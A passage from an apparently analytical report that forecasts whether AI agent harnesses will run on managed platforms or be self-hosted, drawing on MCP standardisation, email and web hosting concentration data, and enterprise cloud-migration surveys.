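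None of the three studies measures where agents run, because a repository does not show who has deployed its code. Their most relevant evidence is on sandboxing, which varies widely between harnesses. In the sample of 70 projects, 17% run commands directly on the host machine, 45% use a separate process, 31% use containers and 7% use WebAssembly, a format for running code with narrowly limited permissions. The detailed results in *Inside the Scaffold* show no standard for interactive agents, although the paper lists isolation among the features that have converged. Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode run commands in the user's ordinary shell, while OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the operating system's own restrictions. DSH refuses to run a command if its sandbox is unavailable. Pi has no sandbox, and its makers tell users to supply their own container.

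Even if everyone agreed on using containers, that wouldn't show where an agent runs, because the same container can run on a laptop, in a company's data centre or on a provider's servers. If anything, similar harnesses make it easier to move an agent between these places, and so to leave a managed platform as well as to join one.

Harness makers have also neglected independent checking. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* found no session record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that produced it. Among the 70 projects, 40% had no audit trail for security events, and only 5% had one designed to reveal tampering. The paper suggests that developers at a terminal have no use for an independently verifiable record, and predicts that harness makers will start competing to offer one in fields where users must prove what an agent did.

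### A shared interface with mixed locations

Murmann and Frenken allow for a dominant design that consists only of an interface. An interface can be a core component because so many of a product's functions depend on it. Once an industry has fixed the interface, the parts on either side can vary independently, and there can be a dominant design even if every part comes in many varieties.

After IBM's System/360 became the dominant design for mainframes, fewer firms entered the business of assembling whole machines. But its standard interfaces let more companies supply compatible parts, and the number of publicly traded firms making subsystems rose from 95 in 1970 to 244 in 1980.

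The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the best candidate for this role in agents. The maker of a ticket tracker can write one MCP server (a program that offers the tracker's functions as tools), and any compatible harness can use it. MCP was not yet dominant in early 2026. Only 14.3% of the 70 projects built their tool systems primarily around it, though this figure leaves out projects that support MCP as an extra. In *Inside the Scaffold*, five of the 13 coding agents support it, including four of the five classed as interactive command-line tools.

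Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the original design connected a single application, such as Claude Desktop, to a server program on the same machine over a connection that stayed open. The server kept track of the session, so later requests had to reach the same server. The version of 28 July 2026 removes sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the break with earlier versions matters most for deployments that spread traffic across many servers.

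This makes tools easier to offer as a large hosted service, which helps managed platforms modestly, but it does not tie the harness to any location. A harness on a company's own server can call a hosted tool, and a managed harness can call a tool inside a company's network through Anthropic's MCP tunnels. MCP could therefore become as standard as Ethernet, and the managed share could still be anywhere between 20% and 80%.

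MCP's governance also makes it harder for one provider to turn the protocol to its own advantage. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* shows that membership is not limited to technology companies. Developers could read and test a release candidate of MCP's July version before it became final. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon* (October 2026) reports a discussion between engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the software company Solo.io about how agents' parts fit together, how agents prove their identity and what they cost to run.

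This is an early stage of negotiation among interested parties, the fifth of Murmann and Frenken's causes. Several of those parties sell managed agents, so they have a stake in where agents run. But they also compete, and each would lose if the standard worked properly only on a rival's platform.

### Could providers tie the parts together?

The argument so far assumes that companies will remain free to combine a model from one supplier with a harness and a sandbox from others, but providers could take that freedom away. Sobota and colleagues point out that a dominant design emerges from the actions of many firms, whereas one firm deliberately creates a platform. If agents develop as platforms, the decisions of three or four companies may matter more than general market tendencies.

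Models and harnesses already show signs of being closely fitted to each other. When Codex CLI shortens a conversation mid-task, it puts the initial context back just above the user's last message, because OpenAI's models were trained with it there. It also uses a separate OpenAI model to score the risk of tool calls from 0 to 100, blocking those above 80, and two more to extract and organise memories from past sessions. A company that connected another lab's model to this harness would lose some of the benefit of that fit. Staying neutral between models also takes effort. Pi's developers maintain a 2,998-line program just to generate its catalogue of model quirks.

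Yet Codex CLI, the harness most closely fitted to its model in *Inside the Scaffold*, runs on the user's computer. A provider can tie its harness to its model and still let customers operate the harness, as Anthropic has done since November. This makes customers more dependent on one model maker, which matters for concentration, but it doesn't change the share of agents that run on managed platforms. Neutral harnesses also remain available. SWE-agent, a research project from Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, can read model output in ten formats, and DSH got its catalogue from Pi instead of writing one.

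A provider would have to tie its model to its own hosting to change where agents run. It could offer its best model only inside its managed service, or charge much more for calls from a customer's harness. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still sell access to their models separately and publish kits for building a harness around them. A provider that stopped doing so would risk losing customers to rivals and open-weight models, though the risk would shrink the further ahead its model was.

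Competition between platforms would not necessarily prevent such a shift. Sobota and colleagues note that several platforms can coexist, as video game consoles do. If three providers each required customers to use their hosting, no one platform would dominate, but all three would count as managed, and their combined share could rise within a year or two. Growth curves from older technologies would not predict such a sudden change, so the forecast needs to give this scenario its own probability.

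## Email and web hosting: the move away from self-run servers

Organisations used to routinely run their own mail servers, but most now use a provider. Email is probably the closest older parallel to an agent's harness, because both have to run day and night, handle confidential material and need regular repair. Web hosting followed a similar path, though many websites now run partly on the owner's server and partly on a provider's network.

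### How public records show who runs a domain's mail

To find out where to deliver a message, the sending server looks up the recipient domain's MX (mail exchanger) record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) uses the example of uva.nl, the University of Amsterdam's domain. Its record points to a server at outlook.com, so Microsoft receives the university's mail. A domain can list several servers, each with a number, and the sender tries the lowest number first. Researchers usually treat whoever runs that first server as the domain's mail provider.

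The server's name can mislead, however. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of gsipartners.com, whose record names mailhost.gsipartners.com, which looks like the company's own server but is Google's. To catch such cases, the researchers also used scans that record how each mail server identifies itself when another computer connects to it. They relied first on the server's security certificate, then on its greeting, and used the name in the record only if neither identified the provider. When they checked samples by hand, this method was right at least 97% of the time. The name alone was right for only 40% of a sample of 200 .com domains with unique mail records.

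Nothing comparable exists for agents, because people outside a company don't need to find its agent harness the way they need to find its mail server.

### Two series that fall at similar rates

*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) has the longer series. Berezin, who runs a measurement project at an email-marketing firm, uses daily DNS snapshots of the million most popular domains, about 659,000 of which have a mail record. Among domains with mail records, the share running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% by 18 July 2026. By then, Google received mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next named provider, the email security company Proofpoint, had 1.9%.

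Liu and colleagues cover a shorter period with a better method. They followed 93,538 domains that had mail records and stayed on a list of popular sites through nine snapshots from June 2017 to June 2021. The share of these domains that hosted their own mail fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, while Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%.

The two series give very different estimates of how common self-hosting is, but much closer estimates of how fast it is shrinking. In Berezin's series, the self-hosted share halved in about ten years, a loss of roughly 7% of the remaining share each year. In the fixed set, the loss was about 9% a year. The rate matters more than the level for a forecast, and both rates are slow enough that self-hosting takes between seven and ten years to halve.

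### Why the levels are so far apart

Most of the gap probably comes from what each researcher counts as self-run. Berezin matches mail server names against a dictionary of known providers. This method can't always identify who runs a server. In *The State of Email Infrastructure* (2026), an earlier article from the same project, 24.1% of domains on 1 January 2026 had a mail server with a generic name such as mail.example.com, and another 25.9% matched no known provider. According to the article, domains with generic names aren't necessarily self-hosted, because GoDaddy, OVH and hundreds of regional hosting firms use such names for their customers' mail by default. Berezin's 22.4% for July is close to January's 24.1%, which suggests that the self-run group is mostly domains with generic names. If so, many of them rent their mail from a small hosting firm, and the true self-run share is well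 below 22.4%.

The same weakness may exaggerate the decline. The dictionary grew from about 80 patterns in January to about 310 in July, and each new pattern lets the project recognise some domains as customers of a provider. A dictionary compiled in 2026 is also likely to cover today's providers better than small hosting firms that closed years ago. Some of the domains in the 2016 figure could have been customers of firms missing from the dictionary.

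Liu and colleagues probably err in the other direction and undercount self-hosting. They count a domain as self-hosted only if its mail server identifies itself under that same domain, so a company that receives mail for five brands on one server of its own would count as self-hosted for one domain at most. In their June 2021 data on US government domains, for example, 21 domains pointed to a server of the Department of Health and Human Services and 18 to one of the Treasury's. A manual check suggested that most of these domains belonged to or were closely connected with the two departments. An organisation that runs its own mail software on a rented virtual machine can also look like a customer of the hosting firm. This accounted for 11 of the 17 errors the researchers could explain in their samples.

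Filtering services make both counts less reliable. A company such as Proofpoint receives a customer's mail, removes the spam and forwards the rest, so the public record names the filter instead of whoever runs the mailboxes. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) infers from several clues that mail for zoom.us goes through Proofpoint to mailboxes at Google. In other cases the customer runs the mailboxes itself. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), which examines universities' move to public clouds, cautions that its mail records identify only who handles inbound mail, and that a university may still store the messages on site. The opposite error can also occur, because Berezin treats a customer as self-hosted if it gives a filtering company's servers its own names.

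Finally, the two studies follow different populations. Berezin's list changes every day, and in 2022 the series switches from the Alexa ranking of popular sites to the Tranco ranking. The self-hosted share can fall even if no owner changes its setup, when an older firm with its own server drops off the list and a new firm that started out on Google replaces it. The other study's fixed set removes this effect but leaves out every organisation founded after 2017.

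The choice of list also greatly affects the providers' shares. Jukka Ruohonen found in *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) that about 24% of popular domains had at least one mail record at Google or Microsoft in late 2019. Berezin's combined figure for July 2026 is 38.6%, a rise of about two points a year. But in the fixed set, the two companies had already reached 39.3% by June 2021. Domains that stay popular for years apparently moved to Google and Microsoft sooner than the rest.

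### Where the departing domains went

Only the fixed set can show where individual domains moved. About 5,300 of the domains that hosted their own mail in 2017 had left that category by 2021. About 1,500 went to Google or Microsoft, more than went to the other top 100 providers combined. The rest moved to smaller providers or no longer had a mail server that answered the scan.

However, the total number of self-hosted domains fell by only about 3,500, so some 1,800 must have entered the category during the same period. Some of these entries are probably artefacts, such as a server that was down during the 2017 scan, and others are presumably organisations that took their mail back. Even in a market moving clearly away from self-hosting, roughly one domain arrived for every three that left, so a forecast for agents should treat a fall in self-hosting as departures minus arrivals.

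### Popular domains, all domains and actual use

Popular domains are more likely than most to belong to organisations with their own technical staff. Liu and colleagues also examined 580,537 randomly chosen .com domains that lasted all four years. Only 1,836 (0.3%) hosted their own mail. The largest provider was GoDaddy, a web hosting firm, with 29.0%. Most of these domains belong to small sites, whose owners use their web host's mail service.

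Rob (2026), in *State of Email DNS 2026*, counted 30.3 million domains in May 2026 and found that Google and Microsoft together had 21.6% of them. The 20 largest providers had 47%, and the other 53% were spread across many registrars, regional hosting companies and self-run servers. W3Techs' *Market shares of email server providers*, a survey of websites, gives the two leaders somewhat more, at 17.0% and 13.5%, and no other firm reaches 4%. Small organisations have thus largely moved to managed email, but they use many different providers.

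Many of these firms serve only one country. Seijsener examined all the domains in five European country zones and found that a local company ranked first in each. In 2025 the five largest providers had 29.1% of domains in Slovakia's zone, 42.3% in Switzerland's, 61.0% in Sweden's, 66.0% in France's and 70.1% in Estonia's, and those shares had been rising. The number of domains using Microsoft's Outlook service also grew, almost doubling between 2020 and 2025 in the three zones with data for the whole period (Sweden, Switzerland and Estonia). Outside Europe the differences between countries are larger. Liu and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft handled mail for 65% of the Brazilian domains in their popular set, but had little presence in China.

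A strong local provider doesn't lower the share of services that run on managed platforms, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator who expected to deal with three American companies.

Counts of domains also include many that nobody uses for mail. *Who is "really" running email?*, by Toorop, notes that the French hosting company OVH automatically creates a mail record whenever a customer registers a domain, even if the customer only wants a website. Toorop therefore counted how often people's computers looked up mail records through one site of Quad9, a public DNS service. Outlook leads among French domains by this measure, although OVH has more domains.

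The table compares the counts by Berezin, Liu and colleagues, Rob and Toorop.

| What the researcher counted | Date | Google | Microsoft | Self-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular domains | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Domains that stayed popular for four years | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Random .com domains | June 2021 | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 30.3 million domains of all kinds | May 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | No figure |
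| Mail look-ups at one Quad9 site | 2025 | 11.1% | 14.6% | 14.4% |

The last row is a rough measure. It counts look-ups rather than messages, more than half of the look-ups came from the Netherlands and Germany, and Toorop, like Berezin, identifies self-run mail by the server's name. Even so, 14.4% is much higher than 0.3%. Organisations that kept their own servers seem to receive far more mail each than those that never had any, which is real evidence for the pattern in the invented example of 100 organisations.

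### Why organisations gave up their mail servers, and who didn't

Running a mail server has become harder, mainly because of spam. *The Email Paradox* (2025), a set of slides from the Swiss technical university EPFL, describes how an independent operator has to meet a growing list of requirements for proving that its mail is genuine. The requirements vary by receiver, and a server that meets them all can still end up on a blocklist. A provider with millions of customers does this work once for all of them.

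The decline in self-run mail servers also makes further decline more likely. Berezin notes that as independent operators disappear, those who remain have to get their mail accepted by systems designed around the two largest providers. Agents lack this mechanism, because one company's harness doesn't need another company's harness to accept its work. Other things being equal, the pressure to give up a self-run harness should therefore be somewhat weaker than the pressure to give up a mail server was. How much weaker is a guess, because none of these studies separates the effect of deliverability from those of price or convenience.

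Those who still run their own servers include large organisations with their own staff, such as the US Treasury, and many hobbyists. Sean Kamath, who commented on Berezin's article, runs two servers for fewer than ten domains, all used by family, despite trouble getting messages into Gmail and Hotmail. On the forum Hacker News, people who had run their own mail for 15 to 35 years said it needed little upkeep. One of them creates a separate address for every website to see which ones sell or leak it.

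Coinerella's *Don't host email yourself* (2026) attributes such success stories to reputation. Receiving systems trust internet addresses that have sent legitimate mail for years, which gives long-standing operators an advantage that newcomers can't easily get. One of the forum's users is a partial counterexample, having moved to new addresses after 25 years without trouble, though he or she kept the same domains. These are anecdotes from people who feel strongly about the subject. If they are typical, self-hosting is shrinking mostly because few newcomers take it up, while veterans continue until they retire. That decline would be slow, and it would be a long time before anyone could tell where it would level off.

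Managed email as a whole passes Anderson and Tushman's test of more than 50% for four years, at least among popular domains, though no single provider comes close to 50%. Self-hosting never exceeded 11.7% in the fixed set of domains, which covers exactly four years. The result would change only if the researchers had missed more than three-quarters of all self-hosters. The test strictly applies to new purchases, and these figures describe everything in use, but a growing majority of everything in use almost certainly means a larger majority of new choices.

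Providers already had a majority when the good data begin, so the series show only how the last third or so of a market behaves. They don't show how long managed email took to grow from nothing to 50%, which is the stage agents may be in now. A forecaster who fits a curve to these series will have to make assumptions about the missing years.

### From one's own web server to somebody else's network

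Website owners originally had to buy a server, connect it to the internet, install the software that sends pages to visitors, and fix whatever broke. Later options shifted some or nearly all of this work to a provider. With shared hosting, a firm keeps many customers' sites on one machine and maintains the software, so customers only have to upload their pages. With a rented cloud machine, the provider maintains the hardware, while the customer installs and maintains the software.

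A site on a rented cloud machine is self-hosted under the operator test used for agents, because the customer operates the software. So a company that outgrew shared hosting and moved to a cloud machine took back the work of running its software, even though a chart of "cloud adoption" would show a move away from self-hosting.

Content delivery networks (CDNs), such as Cloudflare, added a layer of servers in many locations between websites and their visitors. A CDN answers a request from a stored copy if it has one, and otherwise fetches the page from the site's own server (the origin). It also absorbs attacks meant to overwhelm a site with traffic. An owner can put a CDN in front of any of the older arrangements, so the four options coexist, and many sites use two at once.

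*Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) analysed about 150 million domains in 19 zones and found that five US providers hosted more than a third of them, a share that had been growing since 2017. One policy change at Cloudflare moved about 17 million domains to Google Cloud. This made Google the largest provider in the data, with 18% of all domains, more than half of which came from that change. A forecaster who fitted a curve to Google's share would have mistaken the jump for millions of website owners adopting Google Cloud. Data on where agents run could mislead forecasters in the same way if, for example, a large software company moved its built-in agents from one cloud to another.

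### Measuring centralisation in 150 countries

Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, took the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries, according to data from the Chrome browser. For each site they looked up the internet address that visitors connect to and identified the organisation whose network contains it. They then gave each country a centralisation score:

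*S* = Σ (*a*ᵢ / *C*)² − 1/*C*

Here *a*ᵢ is the number of sites that provider *i* serves and *C* is the total number of sites. The score measures how far a country is from having a separate provider for every website, which would give a score of 0. It equals the Herfindahl index minus a small term, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 sites.

Squaring the shares gives extra weight to the largest provider, which a simple "top five" figure does not. The top five providers serve 59% of the sites in both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, but Azerbaijan depends more on one company. Its two largest providers have 42% and 5% of the sites, compared with 33% and 12% in Hong Kong. The two largest alone contribute about 0.18 to Azerbaijan's score and 0.12 to Hong Kong's.

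In May 2023 the average score was 0.1429, and the United States ranked in the middle at 0.1358. Thailand had the highest score, 0.3548, nearly all of it due to Cloudflare, which served about 60% of the country's popular sites. Iran had the lowest, 0.0411, and its largest provider served just 14%. Cloudflare was the largest provider everywhere except Japan, where Amazon led. On the same scale, Google and Microsoft add about 0.08 to the score for email among popular domains, so email is less concentrated than its reputation suggests.

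Habib and colleagues repeated the measurement in May 2025 and report minimal change overall, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new scores. The correlation mostly shows that countries kept their relative positions, since it would be just as high if every score had risen by the same amount. Cloudflare's share did rise in all but four countries, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Brazil's score rose most, from 0.1446 to 0.2354, as Cloudflare's share of sites grew from 36% to 46%. The change in Cloudflare's squared share accounts for about nine-tenths of that increase.

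Russia's score fell further than any other country's, from 0.0554 to 0.0499. Russian providers' share of the country's popular sites rose from 50% to 56% as Russia tried to reduce its dependence on foreign companies under sanctions. But the list of popular Russian sites also changed a great deal, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from sites changing provider and how much from Russians visiting different sites. The same uncertainty applies to every country, because on average only a little over half of the sites on a country's 2023 list were still there in 2025.

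Language and history, as well as politics, seem to matter in the countries that rely least on the global providers. Slovak sites often use Czech hosts, and many sites popular in Afghanistan are in Persian and on Iranian networks. Most sites in these data that avoid global providers such as Cloudflare are customers of a local hosting firm and don't run their own servers. An organisation that hosts its site on its own network would appear among the study's 11,548 smallest providers, indistinguishable from a small hosting firm. One that runs a server over an ordinary business connection would appear under its internet provider.

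### A managed front and a self-run back

Habib and colleagues record Cloudflare as a page's hosting provider whenever a visitor's browser connects to Cloudflare, because they can't see the origin server behind it, which could be anywhere. For example, the owner of the online shop with the double charges could keep the web server in the back office, sign up with Cloudflare and change the shop's DNS settings. Visitors would then connect to Cloudflare, which would answer most requests for product photos itself and pass each order to the back office. The data would show the shop moving from self-hosted to Cloudflare, even though the server, its software and the customer database had not moved.

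Owners have good reasons to do this. The large providers argue that they make sites faster, more reliable and more secure, and owners can get those benefits without rebuilding anything. But Cloudflare requires most customers of its delivery network to use its DNS service too, and Habib and colleagues suspect that some of the centralisation they measured results from provider decisions like this rather than from website owners' choices.

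CDNs are a partial precedent for split agents. They spread very widely while website owners kept their own machines, because adding a managed layer is much easier than moving everything. It is therefore plausible that companies will accept a provider's harness sooner if they can keep the sandbox, files and databases where they are.

The comparison is weaker on control. The provider's harness directs the work in a split agent, whereas the owner's server still runs a website behind a CDN: it sets the price of an order and accepts or rejects it, while the provider mainly passes traffic along. An agent with a self-hosted harness that calls the model through a provider's gateway is a closer match to such a website.

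This also makes it hard to apply the 50% test to web hosting. If the test is about who handles the connection with visitors, Cloudflare alone was above 50% in Thailand and Indonesia in 2023. Its share had not fallen in either country by 2025, but it would have to stay above 50% until 2027 to complete the four years. Across most of the world, no single company is near that level. If the test is instead about who operates the software that produces the pages, the nearest thing a website has to a harness, the address data cannot show this, because a shop with a server in the back office and a shop that rents everything look identical from outside.

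## Storage and company computing: a change that stayed partial

Outside measurements can't show who runs the machine behind a website, but statistical offices and research firms have asked people and companies for more than a decade where they keep their files and run their software. According to the answers, the change has been less complete than the one in email. In 2026, companies with data centres still ran roughly as much of their computing there as with outside firms.

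### How many firms keep files online

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees and counts only cloud services that they pay for. It reports each use of the cloud as a share of the firms that buy any cloud service. Multiplying this figure by the share of all firms that buy cloud services gives a rough series for all firms. The figures for 2014 to 2018 come from Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018), those for 2023 from Eurostat (2025), and the breakdown for 2025 from EUbusiness, which reports Eurostat's data.

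| Share of all EU firms that | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy any cloud service | 19% | 21% | 26% | 45% | 53% |
| Use it for email | 13% | 14% | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Use it to store files | 10% | 13% | 18% | 31% | 38% |
| Rent computing power for their own software | 3% | 4% | 6% | No figure | 15% |

Paid file storage almost quadrupled in eleven years and grew fastest at the end, so it shows no sign of levelling off. The real rise is probably slightly larger. The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* puts the share of firms buying any cloud service in 2014 at 17.8% instead of 19%, presumably because Eurostat's newer figures leave out the United Kingdom, where 42% of firms already bought cloud services in 2018. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 85% of large firms bought some cloud service in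 2025, against 52% of small and medium-sized firms.

These figures show how many firms have started to move, but reveal little about how much they have moved. An accountancy practice that keeps one shared folder online and all its client files on a server in its office counts the same as a firm with no server at all.

Estimates by volume would be better, but they depend heavily on definitions. IDC, a market research company, predicted in 2018 that public clouds would hold 49% of the world's stored data by 2025. IDC (2022) expected 87% of companies' storage capacity to be in the cloud by 2025. The later forecast covered only companies and included private clouds, which can be in a company's own building.

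Hard drive sales suggest an even more lopsided split in favor of the cloud. Western Digital now gets almost 90% of its revenue from cloud customers and only 5 to 6% each from personal computers and consumer products, according to StorageNewsletter (2026). But the company has split off its flash-memory business, and most laptops now use flash, so its sales understate how much people still store on their own devices. Cloud companies also fill many of those drives with data from their own services, which customers never kept on office servers.

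### Files that are in both places

In 2008, 34% of American internet users stored photos online, but only 5% backed up a hard drive there (Pew Research Center, 2008). The best short series for consumers is in Statistics Netherlands' *More Dutch people using cloud-based services* (2017). It reports that 31% of Dutch people aged 12 or over used online storage in 2014, 33% in 2015, 40% in 2016 and 46% in 2017. The EU average was lower and rose more slowly, from 21% in 2014 (Eurostat, reported by Actmedia) to 25% in 2015 and 26% in 2016 (Statistics Netherlands).

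Most of these people probably also kept files on their own devices, since two common uses of cloud storage add a copy of a file without removing the original. Among EU users in 2014, 59% wanted to reach the same files from several devices and 55% wanted a backup, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Dutch people mostly use the cloud for free*.

Synchronised folders, such as those of Dropbox, iCloud and Google Drive, make this automatic. A small program on the user's computer watches a folder and uploads each changed file to the provider, which sends the new version to the user's other devices. The laptop, the phone and the provider's servers then all hold a copy. Businesses use synchronised folders too. Backblaze's *2024 State of the Backup* (2024) reports a poll of 300 American IT decision-makers in which 84% said their organisations used cloud drives that synchronise data.

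The copies are less independent than they look, because the program also synchronises deletions. In another Backblaze poll, reported by StorageNewsletter, 44% of computer owners said they had lost access to data when a shared or synchronised drive was deleted.

Recent consumer polls come mostly from companies with something to sell. Western Digital, which sells drives, surveyed 6,118 people in February 2025 (Club386, *Western Digital survey finds a whopping 87% actively backup their content*). It found that 78% relied on free cloud storage, 45% used an external hard drive and 19% had a storage box on their home network (Channelwise). These figures add up to 142%, so many respondents must use more than one kind of storage. Backblaze, which sells online backup, reported in *2023 State of the Backup* that 65% of Americans who had backed up their whole computer relied mainly on the cloud. Neither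 company's results are surprising given who paid for them.

Storage is therefore a weak guide to where harnesses will run, and company software is a better one. Files are so easy to copy that people never had to choose between their own disk and a provider's. A company could likewise keep two copies of a session record, but each job's harness has to run in one place.

### Where companies run their software

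Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, asks companies every year roughly what percentage of their IT runs in each kind of place. The share in company-owned data centres stayed at about 65% for several years from 2014, according to 451 Research's *Uptime Institute survey findings on enterprise workloads, resiliency and new technologies*. In 2023 it fell below half for the first time, as APMdigest's *The Share of Enterprise Workloads Run in On-Premise Data Centers Falls* reported. During the stable years, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the share would never fall.

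*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts 44% of workloads in company-owned data centres and 46% with third parties. The other 10% run in server rooms and cupboards too small to count as data centres. More than 800 owners and operators took part in April and May, but only 295 answered this question, and they gave rough estimates, so the two-point lead could easily be chance.

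The longer decline is too large to dismiss in the same way. The 44% includes small "edge" sites away from the main data centre. Without them, the share in corporate data centres fell from 58% in 2020 to 38% in 2026, a loss of about 7% of the remaining share each year. Popular domains gave up their own mail servers at close to the same rate. Companies seem to have moved their other software at a similar pace once they began, but they began later than with email.

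The sample probably understates the change, because Uptime surveys people who own or run data centres. It is unlikely to include firms that have closed their last data centre or never had one.

Respondents expect third parties to have 48% of workloads in 2028 and server rooms 8%, which leaves about 44% for company-owned data centres, the same as now. *Most corporate IT is off premises* (Dubie, 2026) gives 42%, which doesn't fit the other two figures. If the trend since 2020 continued, the share in corporate data centres, excluding edge sites, would drop from 38% to about 33%, so respondents are in effect predicting a sharp slowdown. They may be too cautious, but Donnellan and colleagues note that operators have often overestimated how much they would move, which makes a slowdown more plausible.

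The 46% also differs from the managed share that matters for agents, because it includes computing that is self-hosted under the operator test. This covers colocation, in which a company rents space and power in somebody else's building and runs its own machines there, and a company's own software on a rented cloud machine. Colocation and public cloud together make up 31 of the 46 points. Hosting and software as a service (finished applications that a provider runs, such as an online customer database) make up the other 15, and that share has barely changed in recent years. So companies have moved a lot of computing out of their buildings but still operate much of it themselves.

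### A much larger shift, measured by capacity

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, gets a very different result by estimating the capacity of all the world's data centres. Its *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) reports that the largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscale operators, had 48% of capacity at the end of 2025. Colocation firms had another 20%, and the remaining 32% was on companies' own premises, down from 56% in 2018. TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* put the hyperscale share at 44% in the first quarter of 2025, so it rose four points in nine months. Synergy forecasts that hyperscale operators will have 67% of capacity in 2031 and that 19% will be on company premises.

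Uptime's closest equivalent to Synergy's 32% is 54%, which includes server rooms. Most of the difference probably comes from what Synergy counts. Its hyperscale figure covers everything the big operators run, including search engines, social networks, online shops and games, which were never in other companies' own data centres.

A made-up example shows how both results can be right. Suppose companies' workloads need 100 megawatts, divided as in Uptime's survey, with 54 on company premises and 46 elsewhere. If the cloud firms use another 69 megawatts for their own services, the total is 169 megawatts and company premises have 32% of it, even though the companies' choices haven't changed.

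The real gap has other causes too. Uptime doesn't measure the scale of the work, so its average can miss a shift among the largest users. Synergy estimates on-premise capacity by tracking the hardware market, while Uptime relies on what managers think they have.

Companies' own data centres can lose share of total capacity without shrinking. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, said in CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* that on-premise capacity had stayed fairly constant and was now rising as companies installed AI servers. If it had been exactly constant from 2018 to 2025, the fall in its share from 56% to 32% would mean that total capacity grew by 75%, all of it elsewhere. Synergy Research Group said in an earlier release that companies had kept up their spending on equipment but put a growing part of that equipment in colocation.

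A measure like Uptime's is better for forecasting what companies choose, despite its small sample, while Synergy's is better for predicting demand for electricity or chips. Measuring agents by the computing capacity they use would have the same problem as Synergy's measure, because AI companies run many agents for their own research and engineering. That use could grow enormously even if no customer changed where its agents run.

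### Companies that left the cloud

Some companies have moved from the cloud to their own machines. Dropbox originally kept its users' files on Amazon's cloud, then moved most of them to machines of its own design in leased colocation space. Dropbox reported in its 2018 prospectus that in 2016 it paid its outside provider $92.5 million less than in 2015 and spent $53.0 million more on its own infrastructure, a net saving of $39.5 million. Fortune (2018) put the saving over two years at about $75 million. Dropbox also explained that it had to store much of its data twice during the move. A firm that stopped halfway would therefore have been worse off than before.

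Dropbox ended up with about 90% of users' data on its own equipment, according to Fox Business' *Understanding Dropbox's Infrastructure Strategy*. It continued to use Amazon's AWS to reach places far from its three American sites, as Data Center Knowledge described. Its customers used a managed service both before and after the move, which changed only Dropbox's own supplier.

The software firm 37signals, a more ordinary business, went further and moved seven applications from AWS to its own hardware by the summer of 2023. Hansson (2024), in *Our cloud-exit savings will now top ten million over five years*, reports that its annual cloud bill fell from $3.2 million to $1.3 million and that the replacement servers cost about $700,000. Hansson, a co-owner and the company's chief technology officer, says the team running everything didn't have to grow.

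The remaining bill was for file storage, which a four-year contract kept with Amazon until June 2025. In *It's five grand a day to miss our S3 exit*, Hansson (2025) estimated that new storage hardware would cost about $1.5 million and five years of support a little under $1 million. The storage bill was by then almost $1.5 million a year, so the expected saving was nearly $5 million over the five years. Amazon also waived $250,000 in data transfer fees, according to Slashdot's *37signals To Delete AWS Account, Cutting Cloud Costs By Millions*. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, moving the 5 petabytes took under ten days but needed custom software and repeated checks for missing data.

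Neither case shows that most companies would save money by leaving. Storing files is Dropbox's whole business, so it could spread the cost of designing machines over an enormous volume. 37signals already had space and power in its data centre racks and staff who knew how to run the applications. Hansson concedes that renting still makes sense for a new company or one whose load varies widely. Published cases are also a biased sample, because a company that saved $10 million is more likely to publicize its move than one that tried and gave up.

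Many companies nevertheless move some applications back off the public cloud. Uptime Institute's *As capacity demands surge, operators rethink cloud strategies* (2026) reports a survey from October to December 2025 that asked companies whether they had moved any production application off the public cloud in the past year. Of the 189 that answered, 40% had, including 25% that moved applications only to their own data centres. Fewer companies than in 2024 reported moves into the public cloud. But a company that brought back one application out of 300 counts as a yes, so the 40% is compatible with only a small amount of work moving. As with mail servers, companies move in both directions, and heavy users with steady workloads can save the most by returning.

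### Why email went further

Timing is part of the reason this change stayed partial. Company data centres still ran about 65% of workloads in years when more than half of popular domains already used outside mail providers. If in-house computing and in-house mail both decline by about 7% a year, the one that starts declining later will still look mixed after the other no longer does.

Email is also nearly the same product everywhere. A company can leave its own mail server by copying the mailboxes and changing one public record. The rest of its software may include a payroll system, a warehouse database and hundreds of programs that depend on them, each of which needs its own migration plan. Eurostat's figures fit this explanation. In 2025, 85% of the firms that bought cloud services used them for email, while 28% rented computing power for their own software. Some of the firms that didn't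 rent computing power presumably have no software of their own to run, so the difference isn't entirely due to reluctance to move.

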